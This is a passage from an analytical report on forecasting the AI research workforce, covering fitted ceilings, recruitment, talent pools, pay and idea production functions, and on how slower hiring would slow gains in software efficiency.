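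Estimates of growth rates are more robust than estimates of levels. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, while one plausible kind of error could shift the time horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3. An error that changes every year's figure by the same proportion doesn't affect the growth rate. If a headcount is always 30% too high, its doubling time is still right, but any ceiling fitted to it will also be 30% too high.

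Astral Codex Ten suggests using Lindy's law as a default when we have no good model of what drives a trend. Under this law, a trend that has lasted *a* years has a chance of *a* ÷ (*a* + *x*) of lasting at least *x* more. For AI capabilities, counting from 2019, that gives a 22% chance of a change within two years. The same rule gives fast growth in the research workforce a 26% chance of ending within five years if the boom began in 2012, and 56% if it began with ChatGPT in late 2022. The rule is crude and leaves out everything the comparison cases show about money and jobs, but it gives a probability instead of the precise, probably too early date that a badly fitted sigmoid gives.

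The AI research workforce is harder to forecast than time horizons because new data arrive less often. A new model comes out every few weeks, so forecasters can soon tell when a time-horizon curve is wrong. Paper counts come out only once a year, so a mistaken ceiling on the workforce could go uncorrected through several rounds of planning.

### Testing a ceiling before using it

A forecaster can test a fitted ceiling by leaving out the most recent years and fitting the curve again. This example uses the number of papers accepted by the five leading AI conferences from 2017 to 2025. For each year, the forecaster calculates the growth rate (the logarithm of the ratio of that year's count to the previous year's) and the average of the two counts. The forecaster then fits a straight line to growth rate against average count, and the ceiling is the count at which the line reaches zero growth.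 The results below are for data ending in different years.

| Data up to | Fitted ceiling (papers a year) | Papers accepted the following year |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 10,200 | 8,733 |
| 2022 | 10,100 | 12,121 |
| 2023 | 19,300 | 14,399 |
| 2024 | 22,100 | 19,800 |
| 2025 | 63,500 | Not yet known |

In 2022 the field seemed to be 86% of the way to its ceiling, but a year later it was well past the estimated ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues mention a rule of thumb that predictions become reliable once a quantity has passed a third of its ceiling. Following this rule here would have meant trusting a bad forecast, because the estimated ceiling was far too low.

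**A test of the curves should hold out at least three years and try more than one cut-off.** With data up to 2022, the logistic curve predicts 9,800 papers in 2025, and an exponential at the average growth rate predicts 18,700. The true figure was 19,800. With data up to 2021, the logistic predicts 9,900 and the exponential 25,400. The exponential is closer both times, but its second forecast is 28% too high. It would have done far worse in physics, where extending the 1960s growth in American doctorates to 1980 gives about 5,000 a year, roughly five times the real number. A test on held-out years only shows which curve has worked recently, so it can't rule out a bust that hasn't begun.

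It is better to report a range of ceilings than a single one, because the line fitted to all the data up to 2025 is so uncertain that its slope could easily be zero. If the slope is one standard error steeper, the ceiling is about 27,000 papers a year. If it is one standard error shallower, there is no ceiling. A fair summary would be "more than 20,000, with no upper limit from these data". Sandberg and colleagues pass on a suggestion from the forecaster Theodore Modis to fit the curve several times with different weights on the years and keep the highest ceiling. That partly corrects the usual bias toward low ceilings, though the answer may still be too low.

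**A ceiling that moves with each new year of data doesn't count as an estimate.** The fitted ceiling for the conferences rose more than sixfold between the 2022 and 2025 fits. A stable ceiling can be wrong too, as the 2021 and 2022 ceilings were, even though they agreed to within about 1%. It is safer to trust a ceiling only after the yearly increase has been shrinking for several years, as it does past the midpoint of a logistic curve. The conferences are nowhere near that point, since they added 5,401 papers in 2025, more than in any earlier year.

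The ceiling matters little in a short forecast. In the worked example, the field reaches 2.3 after two years with a ceiling of 10 and 2.7 with no ceiling, and most headcounts differ by more than that. A forecast for the mid-2030s does need a ceiling, which for now has to be estimated from evidence about people and money rather than from the curve.

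## Estimating where the ceiling lies

The size of the AI research workforce depends on how many people join each year and how many leave. Forecasters can estimate a ceiling from what limits each flow, such as the supply of able people or the money to pay them. The estimate will still be rough, but it won't depend on the shape of past growth, as a ceiling fitted to past data does.

### How steady recruitment produces a ceiling

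A simple stock-and-flow model uses the same equation that Freeman and Van Reenen applied to biomedicine, with a constant number of entrants:

N(t + 1) = N(t) + E − δ × N(t)

N is the number of researchers, E is the number of people who join each year, and δ is the share of researchers who leave each year. The field stops growing when the number who leave, δN, equals the number who join, E, so its ceiling is K = E ÷ δ.

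A hypothetical field starts with 100,000 researchers, gains 30,000 entrants a year and loses 5% of its researchers each year. In the first year 5,000 people leave, so the field grows by 25%. After five years it has 213,000 researchers, nearly 11,000 of them leave each year, and growth has fallen to about 9%. The ceiling is 600,000 researchers, because at that size the 5% who leave each year would equal the 30,000 who enter.

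This field's growth fell from 25% to 9% without any shock. The same number of people join every year, so it would be a mistake to attribute the slowdown to a funding cut or a shortage of talent. A logistic curve would also be misleading, because its yearly increase starts to shrink only once a field has passed half its ceiling. This field's yearly increase shrinks from the beginning, and after five years the field is only a little over a third of the way to 600,000.

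The ceiling depends heavily on the share of researchers who leave each year. If 3% leave instead of 5%, the ceiling rises to a million, and if 10% leave, it falls to 300,000. First-year growth varies much less. It would be 27% if 3% leave and 20% if 10% leave.

Staff turnover at a company is a poor guide to this share. The Chinese commentator 宁明亮Seerning (2026) cites figures showing that Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785 (*AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里*). Many of those who left probably stayed in the field by joining other AI companies.

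The number of entrants is also unlikely to stay constant. The table starts from the same invented field and changes only the intake.

| Entrants each year | After 5 years | After 10 years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 30,000 | 213,000, growing 9% a year | 301,000, growing 5% a year | Levels off at 600,000 |
| Rise by 10% a year | 245,000, growing 15% a year | 459,000, growing 12% a year | Keeps growing by 10% a year |
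| Fall by 20% a year | 167,000, growing 1% a year | 158,000, shrinking 3% a year | Shrinks after a peak in year 6 |

The workforce has no ceiling while recruitment keeps growing, so the forecaster has to work out what would stop that growth. In the last row, recruitment starts falling after the first year but the workforce keeps growing for six, so hiring figures would reveal the problem long before a headcount did.

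### Where new researchers could come from

New PhD graduates can't sustain the growth that frontier companies are used to. Suppose, as before, that these companies employ 10,000 researchers and want 40% more each year. They would need 4,000 extra people in the first year, which is more than all the physics doctorates American universities awarded in 2024–25 plus the computer science doctorates from the 63 departments that the Computing Research Association tracks over time. In the sixth year alone they would need more than 21,000. Universities in other countries train many more people, but no doctoral system doubles its output every two years for long, and enrolment in American computer science doctorates has just fallen.

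Most recruits would therefore have to come from other work, such as software, physics, mathematics or academic AI research. Stanford HAI counted 258,000 AI papers for 2024. If they averaged five authors per paper and 2.2 papers per author, the guesses used above for the leading conferences, they had about 590,000 distinct authors. This is a very rough estimate of the part of the pool closest to AI research.

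Nobody knows what share of them could do useful research at a frontier company. If it is 1%, the companies already employ more researchers than the pool could supply. If it is 10%, the pool is 59,000, and growth of 40% a year would use it up by early 2032. If it is a third, the pool is 195,000 and would last until late 2035. Counting physicists and programmers who have never published on AI would enlarge the pool, but at 40% annual growth, doubling it would make it last only two more years.

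Some skills can be learned only by working on very large training runs. 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the market for AI talent, points out that only a few companies have enough chips and data to give people that experience. The number of people who can lead such runs therefore depends on how many companies attempt them, and more graduates would not directly increase that number.

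New staff also take time to become fully productive. Suppose a company doubles its research staff from 1,000 to 2,000 in a year, and newcomers are half as productive as experienced researchers in their first year. It then has the equivalent of 1,500 experienced researchers. If it stops hiring, that number still rises by a third over the next year as the newcomers learn. A hiring slowdown would therefore take time to affect research output.

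Short tenures can make this problem look worse than it is. According to 宁明亮Seerning, Anthropic's pool of researchers grew by about 150% in a year, and their median tenure is 0.8 years. Growth alone explains a median that low, so it isn't evidence of high turnover. When a group grows 2.5-fold in a year, at least 60% of its members joined during that year, so the median tenure must be below one year even if nobody left.

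**Migration.** Frontier companies in the United States and the universities that train their recruits rely heavily on people born elsewhere. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) notes that the vast majority of Chinese AI researchers who go to American institutions stay there. In the invented field above, suppose 40% of entrants come from abroad and new rules halve their number. Entrants then drop from 30,000 to 24,000, first-year growth from 25% to 19%, and the ceiling to 480,000.

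Immigration rules that raise the cost of hiring affect some employers much more than others. In September 2025 the United States imposed a $100,000 fee on many new petitions for H-1B visas, its main visa for skilled workers. Anthropic spends slightly more than that per employee every month, on average. The fee would hardly deter a frontier company, but it could easily stop a university from hiring a postdoc, which would shrink the pool of researchers a few years later. Companies can also hire abroad, as OpenAI and Google DeepMind do in London, so strict American rules would reduce the number of researchers worldwide by less than the number in the United States.

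### What companies can pay for

Anthropic's staff cost $1.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or $106,920 per employee per month, according to Kabir's *Anthropic’s employee bill hit $1.7 billion in one quarter* (2026). That is nearly $1.3 million a year, averaged over everyone from researchers to salespeople. IT之家's *人均月烧10万美元，Anthropic员工成本曝光* (2026), which relays a *Business Insider* report, adds that $1.1 billion of the total was stock. Excluding stock, the cost was about $450,000 a year per person.

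Anthropic can afford this because its revenue has grown even faster. In 2023 staff cost more than twice the company's revenue, but in the first nine months of 2026 they cost about 15% of it, and in the third quarter alone about 10%. The money available sets a ceiling of its own:

K = revenue × share spent on researchers' pay ÷ cost per researcher

If the frontier companies together earned $1 trillion a year from AI and spent 10% of it on staff, and 30% of that on researchers, they could pay for about 23,000 researchers at Anthropic's present average cost per employee. That is only a little more than twice the assumed 10,000, and growth of 40% a year would reach it by the middle of 2029. If a researcher cost $450,000, the same budget would pay for about 67,000, so high pay lowers the ceiling unless revenue keeps up. The estimate is crude, since researchers earn more than the average employee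 and Google and Meta can also pay them out of advertising revenue.

AI companies also have to divide their money between researchers and chips. *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure rose from $2.3 billion in the first half of 2025 to $8.9 billion in the first half of 2026, while its staff costs rose from about $0.5 billion to $3.2 billion. Staff costs therefore grew from 19% to 26% of the two combined.

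About three-quarters of the rise in Anthropic's staff costs was stock, which uses no cash that could have bought compute, so the rise does not mean the company was putting people ahead of chips. Paying in stock works well while investors value the shares highly. If the share price fell sharply, Anthropic would have to offer more cash or more shares to attract the same people, or hire fewer of them.

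The larger financial risk is probably the compute bill. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion and its compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. The cash would cover staff costs at the third-quarter rate for 19 years, but it covers only a sixth of the commitments. If a company misses its revenue target, it can cut hiring much more easily than it can cancel its compute contracts.

Companies may also stop wanting more people while they can still afford them. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic warns in its filing that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to get AI to improve AI. IT之家 reports that Anthropic also writes in the filing that concentrated talent matters more than headcount. Anthropic has still hired very quickly, but a company with these beliefs could decide at short notice that it has enough researchers.

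### The survey of young mathematicians

AI could also reduce the number of people who want to do research. The best recent evidence comes from mathematics, where AI systems solved a series of well-known open problems in 2026. *Early career researcher responses to AI in math* (Brandenberger, Mularczyk and Woodruff, 2026), by three graduate students at MIT, surveyed 268 mathematicians between 17 September and 8 October. About 85% were graduate students and the rest were postdocs. They came from nearly 60 institutions, mostly in the United States.

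Of the 266 who answered the question, 69.9% said they had become less likely to stay in academic mathematics over the previous couple of months. Radar Digital's *AI makes 70% of young mathematicians rethink career* (2026) reports that 76.3% expected AI to make it harder to get an academic post. More than three-quarters said AI had reduced their motivation for research, according to DeepTech's *青年数学家道心破碎，MIT数学系调研* (2026).

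Some respondents worried mainly about money. One pointed out that a university could buy a professor a lot of AI use for a twentieth of what a postdoc costs. Others disliked the work when AI did the interesting part. But one respondent thought it equally plausible that the field would need more mathematicians to keep up with AI.

The sample is not representative. Brandenberger and colleagues spread the survey through departmental mailing lists, group chats and word of mouth, so people with strong feelings about AI may have been more likely to answer. They call the survey an informal temperature check and warn that their own views may have influenced the questions. Almost everyone answered before 6 October, when OpenAI released more than 700 AI-generated solutions to open problems, so respondents' views may have changed since.

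The survey also measured intentions, and it did not measure how far the probability of staying in academia had fallen. Suppose half of young mathematicians would once have stayed, and the 70% who reported a fall became 10 percentage points less likely to stay. The share staying would drop from 50% to 43%, which would be a serious loss for mathematics but far smaller than a 70% fall in recruitment. Everyone surveyed had already entered the field. Students choosing whether to start a doctorate have invested less in mathematics, so the same worries may put them off more easily, but the survey doesn't test this.

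The short-term effect on AI research could be positive or negative. A mathematician who gives up on academia may well take a job at an AI company, and one respondent was considering a move into AI safety. But a few years later, there would be fewer trained mathematicians to recruit. Students could then lose interest in AI research too, if they expect AI systems to do that work. There is little sign of this so far, since applications for computing doctorates were still rising in 2025.

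### Shortages of people and shortages of jobs

The number of researchers can level off because companies can't find more people or because they don't want more. The job market differs between these two cases, even though the headcount looks the same.

| Indicator | Too few able people | Too little demand |
|---|---|---|
| Pay offered to new hires | Rises | Stalls or falls |
| Open posts | Stay open for longer | Companies withdraw them |
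| Qualified applicants per post | Few | Many |
| Junior posts | Companies lower requirements and train people | Companies cut these first |
| People who leave a company | Go to its rivals | Often leave the field |

Most of the recent evidence on pay fits a shortage of people. At OpenAI's London office, average pay including stock rose from £1.1 million in 2024 to £2.3 million in 2025, according to IT之家's *OpenAI伦敦分部去年人均薪酬超230万英镑，堪比英超球星* (2026), which relays a *Guardian* report. The startup Serval is offering $30,000 signing bonuses to fill 100 engineering posts, according to Main Street Independent's *Companies pay big bonuses and premiums to win AI-skilled workers* (2026).

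Pay has also risen for people at the start of their careers. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists earn around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek. In China, one researcher told 智能涌现 that an ordinary AI researcher now expects at least 2 million yuan a year, twice as much as a year earlier. Doctoral interns working on the most important projects can earn 5,000 to 6,000 yuan a day, while the average doctoral intern two years ago earned 10,000 yuan a month.

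Demand also shows signs of weakening. Meta's count of research scientists was flat over the year, and in October 2025 the company cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, though it spared its new, expensively recruited team. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) quotes a recruiter who says that only about a dozen Chinese companies can still sustain heavy spending on pretraining, the most expensive stage of building a model. Some of the senior staff who left China's large technology companies went to help traditional industries adopt AI, so by a strict definition they have left the research workforce.

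Average pay can be misleading because it also depends on the mix of senior and junior staff. Suppose a company has 50 senior researchers who earn $2 million each and 100 juniors who earn $350,000 each. Average pay is $900,000. If AI lets the company cut half the juniors, the average rises to $1,175,000, even though nobody got a raise and a third of the staff are gone. A rising share price can also mislead by making existing stock awards look more generous. A forecaster should therefore track cash offers for the same grade of job and the number of junior openings. Published figures on those openings are scarce. Denain and Hutcheson collected the shares of job postings for research and sales, but their data don't separate junior from senior posts.

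Some warning signs lie outside the job market. 宁明亮Seerning argues that AI pay depends on how much cash the largest buyers have. The four biggest cloud companies plan to spend more than $700 billion on data centres and chips in 2026, over 70% more than the year before, and Amazon's capital spending is about to exceed the cash it earns from operations. On this view, pay could fall quickly if, in the same quarter, capital spending began to shrink, borrowing slowed and lenders demanded higher interest. These signs might appear well before any fall in the number of researchers, as with the physics jobs of 1968 and the exhibitors who left AI conferences in the 1980s.

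### Whether talent is already scarce

Todd expects the talent pool to last through this decade, and the arithmetic mostly supports him. At 40% growth a year, the number of frontier researchers would rise from 10,000 to about 38,000 by late 2030, or 6.5% of the people who publish on AI. Starting salaries of $350,000 should attract plenty of physicists and programmers, and mathematicians may join them because of the troubles in academic mathematics.

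The evidence for the opposing case comes from the top of the market. A headhunter told 智能涌现 that only about 200 people in China could lead a large pretraining effort, and a recruiter at ByteDance recalled a list of a few hundred core researchers in 2024. Much of the hiring at this level moves the same people between companies. ChinaTechNews reports that nearly 70 specialists left ByteDance's main AI research team in a year and that roughly 30 of them went to Tencent. Pay packages for the most sought-after people reach 20 million yuan, or $2.8 million. Kabir mentions a researcher who joined Meta for a package reportedly worth over $1 billion and left after a year.

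Both can be true, because the 200 are people who have already led such work, and few others have had the chance to try. Companies pay these leaders so much partly because the leaders know what their last employer did and can save a rival months of failed experiments. Pay can therefore be very high even if plenty of other people could learn the job. A shortage of leaders would limit the total number of researchers only if newcomers were of little use without them. In that case, if each of the 200 could direct 50 researchers, China's limit would be 10,000 until more people gained the same experience. That may happen slowly, because only a dozen companies still do this work.

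The pool of people who could contribute to AI research is unlikely to run out before 2030. New hires will probably be less experienced on average than earlier hires, so headcount could grow faster than useful research effort.

### A range of dates

The estimates of money and people give three possible ceilings. The table assumes that there are 10,000 frontier researchers in late 2026 and that their number grows by 40% a year, slowing along a logistic curve as it approaches each ceiling.

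| Ceiling | Basis | Growth falls below 20% a year | Researchers in late 2036 | Growth in 2036 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23,000 | $1 trillion in revenue, at Anthropic's present cost per employee | Late 2028 | 23,000 | About zero |
| 59,000 | A tenth of the people who publish on AI | Mid-2031 | 54,000 | 3% |
| 195,000 | A third of the people who publish on AI | End of 2034 | 127,000 | 13% |

The lowest ceiling is probably too low, because companies can hire juniors for much less than $1.3 million. The highest is probably too high, because many AI papers apply existing methods to problems that have little to do with frontier models. **A reasonable range for when growth drops below 20% a year is therefore 2028 to 2034, with 2031 as the middle estimate.** Growth in the mid-2030s would then be between zero and 13% a year.

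The middle date depends far more on the share of AI authors who could do frontier research than on the current growth rate. Starting from growth of 30% a year instead of 40% moves the date by less than six months. The share used here, one tenth, is a guess. Recruitment records could improve it, for example by showing how often companies hire people with no AI publications and how those people perform after a year or two.

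The range also assumes that the workforce's growth slows smoothly and that the workforce doesn't shrink. If investors lost confidence, or companies decided that AI systems could replace new recruits, hiring could fall within a year, whatever the size of the pool.

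## Turning researcher numbers into a rate of progress

If growth in the research workforce drops below 20% a year around 2031, most of the resulting slowdown in AI progress would come later, as improvements got harder to find and fewer additional researchers joined to find them. Progress wouldn't slow by the same proportion in the same year, because the existing researchers would still be at work. Economists describe this with an idea production function, an equation that calculates the rate of progress from research inputs and how advanced the technology already is.

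### From headcount to growth rate

Most studies use a version that the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995:

dS/dt = k × L^λ × S^(1 − β)

- S is software efficiency, and dS/dt is how fast it is rising at a given moment.
- L is the size of the research workforce.
- k is a constant that sets the units.
- λ, the labour exponent, determines how much extra people help. If λ is 1, doubling the workforce doubles the pace. If λ is 0.5, doubling it raises the pace by only 41%, because researchers duplicate one another's work or have to wait for one another.
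- β, the difficulty exponent, determines how fast improvements get harder to find. If β is 0, a fixed group of researchers can raise efficiency by the same percentage every year forever. If β is 0.5, the percentage they can add each year halves whenever efficiency quadruples.

Dividing both sides by S gives the growth rate of software efficiency, g:

g = k × L^λ ÷ S^β

More researchers raise g, and every past improvement lowers it. If the workforce grows at a rate n, the top of the fraction grows at λn. The bottom grows at βg, because S itself is growing at g. So g rises when λn is larger than βg and falls when it is smaller. It settles where the two are equal:

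g = λn ÷ β

The ratio λ ÷ β is the returns to research effort, r (unrelated to the r in the logistic curve), so the result shortens to g = r × n, where g is the long-run growth rate of efficiency and n is the growth rate of the workforce. If the workforce stops growing, efficiency keeps rising, but g falls towards zero.

Here g and n are continuous rates, the natural logarithms of the yearly growth factors. Efficiency that triples every year has a g of 1.10, and a workforce that grows 1.73-fold a year has an n of 0.55.

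### When the workforce stops growing

Suppose λ is 1 and β is 0.5, so r is 2. If the workforce has long grown 1.73-fold a year, software efficiency triples every year, because 1.73 squared is about 3. The table shows what happens when hiring then slows, comparing a workforce that stops growing with one that still grows by 10% a year. The yearly pace is the factor by which efficiency would grow in a year if it kept growing at that moment's rate.

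| Years after the change | Yearly pace, no growth | Total gain, no growth | Yearly pace, 10% growth | Total gain, 10% growth | Total gain at the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 1 | 3.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 3 |
| 2 | 1.7 | 4.4 | 1.8 | 4.9 | 9 |
| 5 | 1.3 | 14 | 1.5 | 20 | 243 |
| 10 | 1.2 | 42 | 1.3 | 104 | 59,000 |

After five years without workforce growth, efficiency would have risen 14-fold instead of 243-fold. If the workforce grew 10% a year, efficiency would still rise only 20-fold.

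The slowdown is gradual because of how much research the field has already done. A workforce that has always grown 1.73-fold a year has done, in its whole history, only as much work as its present members would do in 1.8 years. With λ at 1, each doubling of this cumulative effort brings r doublings of efficiency, which here means a fourfold gain. A workforce of constant size takes 1.8 years to double the total, another 3.6 years to double it again, and then another 7.3. For any λ and β, if progress had settled before growth stopped, the gain after t years is

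(1 + λnt)^(1/β)

where n is the workforce's old growth rate. For five years in the example, that is 3.75 squared, or 14.

A forecaster who misses this delay may apply the new long-run rate immediately. For a workforce that grows by 10% a year, that rate is 1.21-fold a year, which gives a gain of only 2.6-fold over five years instead of 20-fold. A forecast with this error shows progress dropping sharply in the same year as hiring.

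Layoffs would slow progress much sooner than a ceiling would, because g depends on the number of researchers as well as on its growth. If half the researchers left at once and nobody replaced them, the yearly pace in the example would fall immediately from 3-fold to 1.73-fold, and the five-year gain would be less than sixfold. A bust like the one in 1970s physics would have this kind of effect if it shrank the total workforce and not only the intake.

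The equation also provides a check on Todd's guess that two years' worth of progress would take five to seven years if both inputs slowed. If compute grows only 1.5-fold a year and the workforce stops growing, the same gain in effective compute takes 4.6 years. If the workforce still grows by 10% a year, it takes 4.2 years. Both figures are slightly below his range, but neither includes the effect of the experiments that researchers could no longer run.

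### How much rests on λ and β

In the next table, efficiency is tripling at the start and the workforce has been growing 1.73-fold a year. The last three columns show the gain over the next five years.

| λ | β | r | Workforce keeps growing 1.73-fold | Grows 10% a year | Stops growing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 | 243 | 42 | 32 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 | 243 | 20 | 14 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 48 | 17 | 14 |
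| 1 | 1 | 1 | 30 | 8 | 6.5 |

Once the workforce stops growing, L^λ is constant, so the gain depends only on β. The gain is five times as large at β = 0.25 as at β = 1.

If r is 1, the workforce's old growth rate would support only 1.73-fold efficiency growth a year, not a tripling, so progress would slow even if the workforce kept growing at that rate. A forecaster who chooses values like these has to explain why efficiency is growing faster than the model allows in the long run. The workforce may have grown faster in the recent past, or some other input may be contributing.

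If the tripling is steady, the ratio of λ to β must be 2, so a λ of 1 or less means a β of 0.5 or less. The 14-fold gain is then the worst case for a workforce that stops growing but doesn't shrink. More duplication among researchers makes the slowdown milder, because growth in headcount was contributing less to progress before it stopped.

### Evidence from chips, crops and drugs

Bloom and colleagues tested the assumption that β is 0, which would let a fixed number of researchers keep Moore's Law going indefinitely. The 18-fold rise in chip researchers contradicts that assumption, as does the falling output per researcher in crops and medicine. Output per researcher also fell in more than 85% of the companies they examined, by an average of about 10% a year.

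Research productivity has also fallen across the United States economy as a whole, by a factor of 41 since the 1930s. This figure includes new fields, so they have not made up for the decline in old ones.

These declines don't show how large β is. When progress is steady, output per researcher falls as fast as the workforce grows, whether β is large or small. Forecasters can estimate r by dividing the growth rate of progress by the growth rate of the workforce. For chips, that is 35% divided by about 6.8%, or roughly 5. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024), a survey of methods for estimating these parameters, gives 0.27 for the American economy, which is 1.41% divided by 5.15%. So a doubling of research effort came with about five doublings of chip density but only about a quarter of a doubling of economic productivity.

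Erdil and colleagues also refitted the economy-wide data with a model that allows for random shocks. They got a similar r, 0.25, but could not rule out that the number of researchers had no effect on productivity. They think the data alone give little reason to believe that more researchers caused the growth. That criticism is fair for the whole economy, where a given researcher's work is only loosely linked to national productivity. It has less force for AI software, which improves mainly because people work on it, although two smooth trends are still weak evidence that one caused the other.

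### Estimates for software

Software research gives closer comparisons. The table lists central estimates of r, with 90% ranges where the source gives them.

| Field | r | 90% range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stockfish, a chess program | 0.8 | | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.2–3.1 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8–2.4 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.6 | 0.5–3.7 | Erdil and colleagues |
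| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.3–6.9 | Erdil and colleagues |

Stockfish has by far the best data, with 255 measurements of its efficiency between 2013 and 2024 and daily counts of the tests its developers ran. Efficiency grew 55% a year and testing 23%, so dividing one by the other gives an r of 2.4. The full statistical fit gives 0.8. Dividing growth rates works only once progress has settled at its long-run rate, and Stockfish's had not. Its efficiency jumped in 2020, when its developers added a neural network. Dividing growth rates could easily mislead in AI too, because headcounts and methods there have also changed abruptly.

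For each of the other four fields, Erdil and colleagues had only one average rate of efficiency growth, so they combined it with broad starting assumptions about the parameters. They measured research effort by counting distinct authors in OpenAlex.

*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) used a similar method but measured effort by papers and added language models. Its central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9 across three AI subfields, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). The 90% ranges are wide and extend well below 1 in two of the three subfields. Values above 1 have attracted attention because progress could then accelerate if AI systems did the research, but 1 is not a special threshold when the workforce is human.

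Ho and Whitfill also estimated r more directly, using OpenAI's figures from 2022 to 2025. Each year, the company's staff grew about 2.3-fold and the training efficiency of language models roughly tripled, which gives an r of 1.3 if staff are the only research input. The estimate falls to about 1 if the company's fast-growing compute is also counted as an input.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, uses data from a longer period. For large problems, the median type of algorithm has become 28% more efficient each year. From 1970 to 2014, American programming jobs grew 12-fold and computer science degrees grew 20- to 25-fold, or roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28% by 7% gives an r of about 4, which Eth and Davidson treat with particular caution.

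Their overall guess for r in AI is between 1 and 4. They start from estimates like those in the table and adjust upwards, because training efficiency doesn't include better fine-tuning or entirely new capabilities. If compute stopped growing, they would lower the range to between 0.5 and 2. Most of this evidence fits an r of 2, the value used in the worked example, but it also fits an r of 1.

### Why λ and β are hard to separate

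The slowdown after hiring stops depends on β, but most data can be used to estimate only the ratio of λ to β. When the workforce and efficiency both grow exponentially, any λ fits the data as long as β changes in proportion. Erdil and colleagues calculate that, as a result, 67 years of American data provide only as much information as about three independent observations.

The separate estimates for AI show the problem. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. A λ of 1.40 would mean that doubling the researchers multiplied the pace by 2.6, which Ho and Whitfill call unrealistic. The β is no more reliable, because the method they borrowed from Erdil and colleagues starts with a median of 1 for β, before any data are used, and a single growth rate can't change it much.

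Other evidence points to a λ below 1. Erdil and colleagues cite a meta-analysis by Sequeira and Neves that found fairly strong diminishing returns to adding research effort. The Stockfish fit gives a λ of 0.39 and a β of 0.48, though its input is computer tests rather than researchers.

The basic reason is that researchers can duplicate each other's work. If two teams find the same algorithm, the second adds nothing new, whereas a factory that doubles its staff and machines can make twice as many robots. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that λ can't stay constant as a workforce grows without limit, because some steps have to follow others. For example, no number of engineers could double a factory's productivity in ten minutes. How many researchers can work usefully at once depends on the tools for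 dividing up their work and combining the results.

If AI companies have been hiring faster than those tools improve, slower hiring would reduce progress by less than the equation predicts. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so this is unlikely to make much difference at today's headcounts. Trammell also proposes an experiment that might give a better estimate of λ. Increasingly large groups of AI agents would work on the same research problem for a fixed time, to measure how much faster the larger groups progress. The result would apply only roughly to people, since agents can share their code and notes instantly.

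The best direct evidence that AI ideas are getting harder to find is also weak. *Are New Ideas in AI Getting Harder to Find?* (Harrison, 2024) looked for a growing burden of knowledge, meaning that researchers must learn more before they can add anything new. The sample had 5,186 papers from 12 long-running journals and conferences, and 1,422 well-cited arXiv preprints. The average number of authors and references per paper rose between 1983 and 2023, and rose faster among the preprints.

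A commenter, Aaron Scher, objected that changing norms could explain both trends, since graduate students now have to publish more and can do so by joining one another's papers. Harrison conceded that the original wording was too strong and called the result a weak update on a fairly strong prior. Team sizes have also risen on patents, which academic norms can't explain. This makes a β above 0 more likely but doesn't help a forecaster choose between 0.25 and 1.

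### Counting the right researchers

Estimating r involves dividing by workforce growth, so the result depends on who is counted. If efficiency triples every year, a workforce that doubles every year, as Anthropic's research staff may have done, implies an r of 1.6. The number of papers at the five leading conferences grows by 30% a year, which implies an r of 4.2. The broadest count of AI papers grows by 8.8% a year, which implies an r of 13, a value that is hard to believe.

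Estimating r from one count of researchers and applying it to another is a serious error. For example, an r of 4.2 combined with research staff that double every year implies that efficiency is now growing 18-fold a year. A forecaster can catch this mismatch by checking that r times the current growth rate of the workforce equals the current rate of progress.

With a consistent count, much of the uncertainty about r cancels out. In the long run g is proportional to n, so if n halves, g eventually halves too, whatever r is. But the chosen count may still not track research effort. For example, AI-assisted papers or a growing sales staff would make effort appear to grow faster than it does and bias r downwards.

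**Weaker recruits.** If companies hire the best people first, each new group of researchers adds less than the one before. Erdil and colleagues cite Ekerdt and Wu, who argue that even careful measures of research effort may miss this. If headcount grows by 40% a year while average ability falls by 5%, effort grows by only 33%. With an r of 2, efficiency then grows 1.77-fold a year in the long run instead of 1.96-fold. A measured r already reflects any steady decline in ability, so the decline changes a forecast only if it speeds up or slows down. It may well speed up if companies use up the most qualified tenth of AI authors by the early 2030s.

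When hiring stops, inexperience has the opposite effect. In a workforce that has been growing 1.73-fold a year, 42% of researchers are newcomers. If they start out half as productive as the rest, average productivity rises by about 27% over the next year as they gain experience. In the worked example, this raises the five-year gain from 14-fold to about 19-fold.

Every AI company also relies on ideas from outside researchers. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, a technique inspired by computer vision research. Ho and Whitfill point out that the number of researchers and the amount of compute probably grow more slowly in academia than at AI companies, so including academia would raise the estimate of r.

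It would also soften the effect of a hiring freeze at one company. Suppose a company's progress depends equally on its own staff, who grow 2.3-fold a year, and on an outside field that grows 1.3-fold. The geometric mean of the two growth rates is about 1.73-fold, the rate in the worked example. If the company stops hiring while the field keeps growing, the mean falls to 1.14-fold. With an r of 2, the company's efficiency still grows 1.3-fold a year in the long run. This protection is probably shrinking as companies publish less of their best work, although researchers who change employers still take ideas with them.

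Some improvements help only very large models. The Transformer saves a great deal of compute in large training runs but relatively little in small ones. Chan and colleagues warn that the usual estimates may therefore credit researchers with progress that came from growing compute, which would make their values of r too high.

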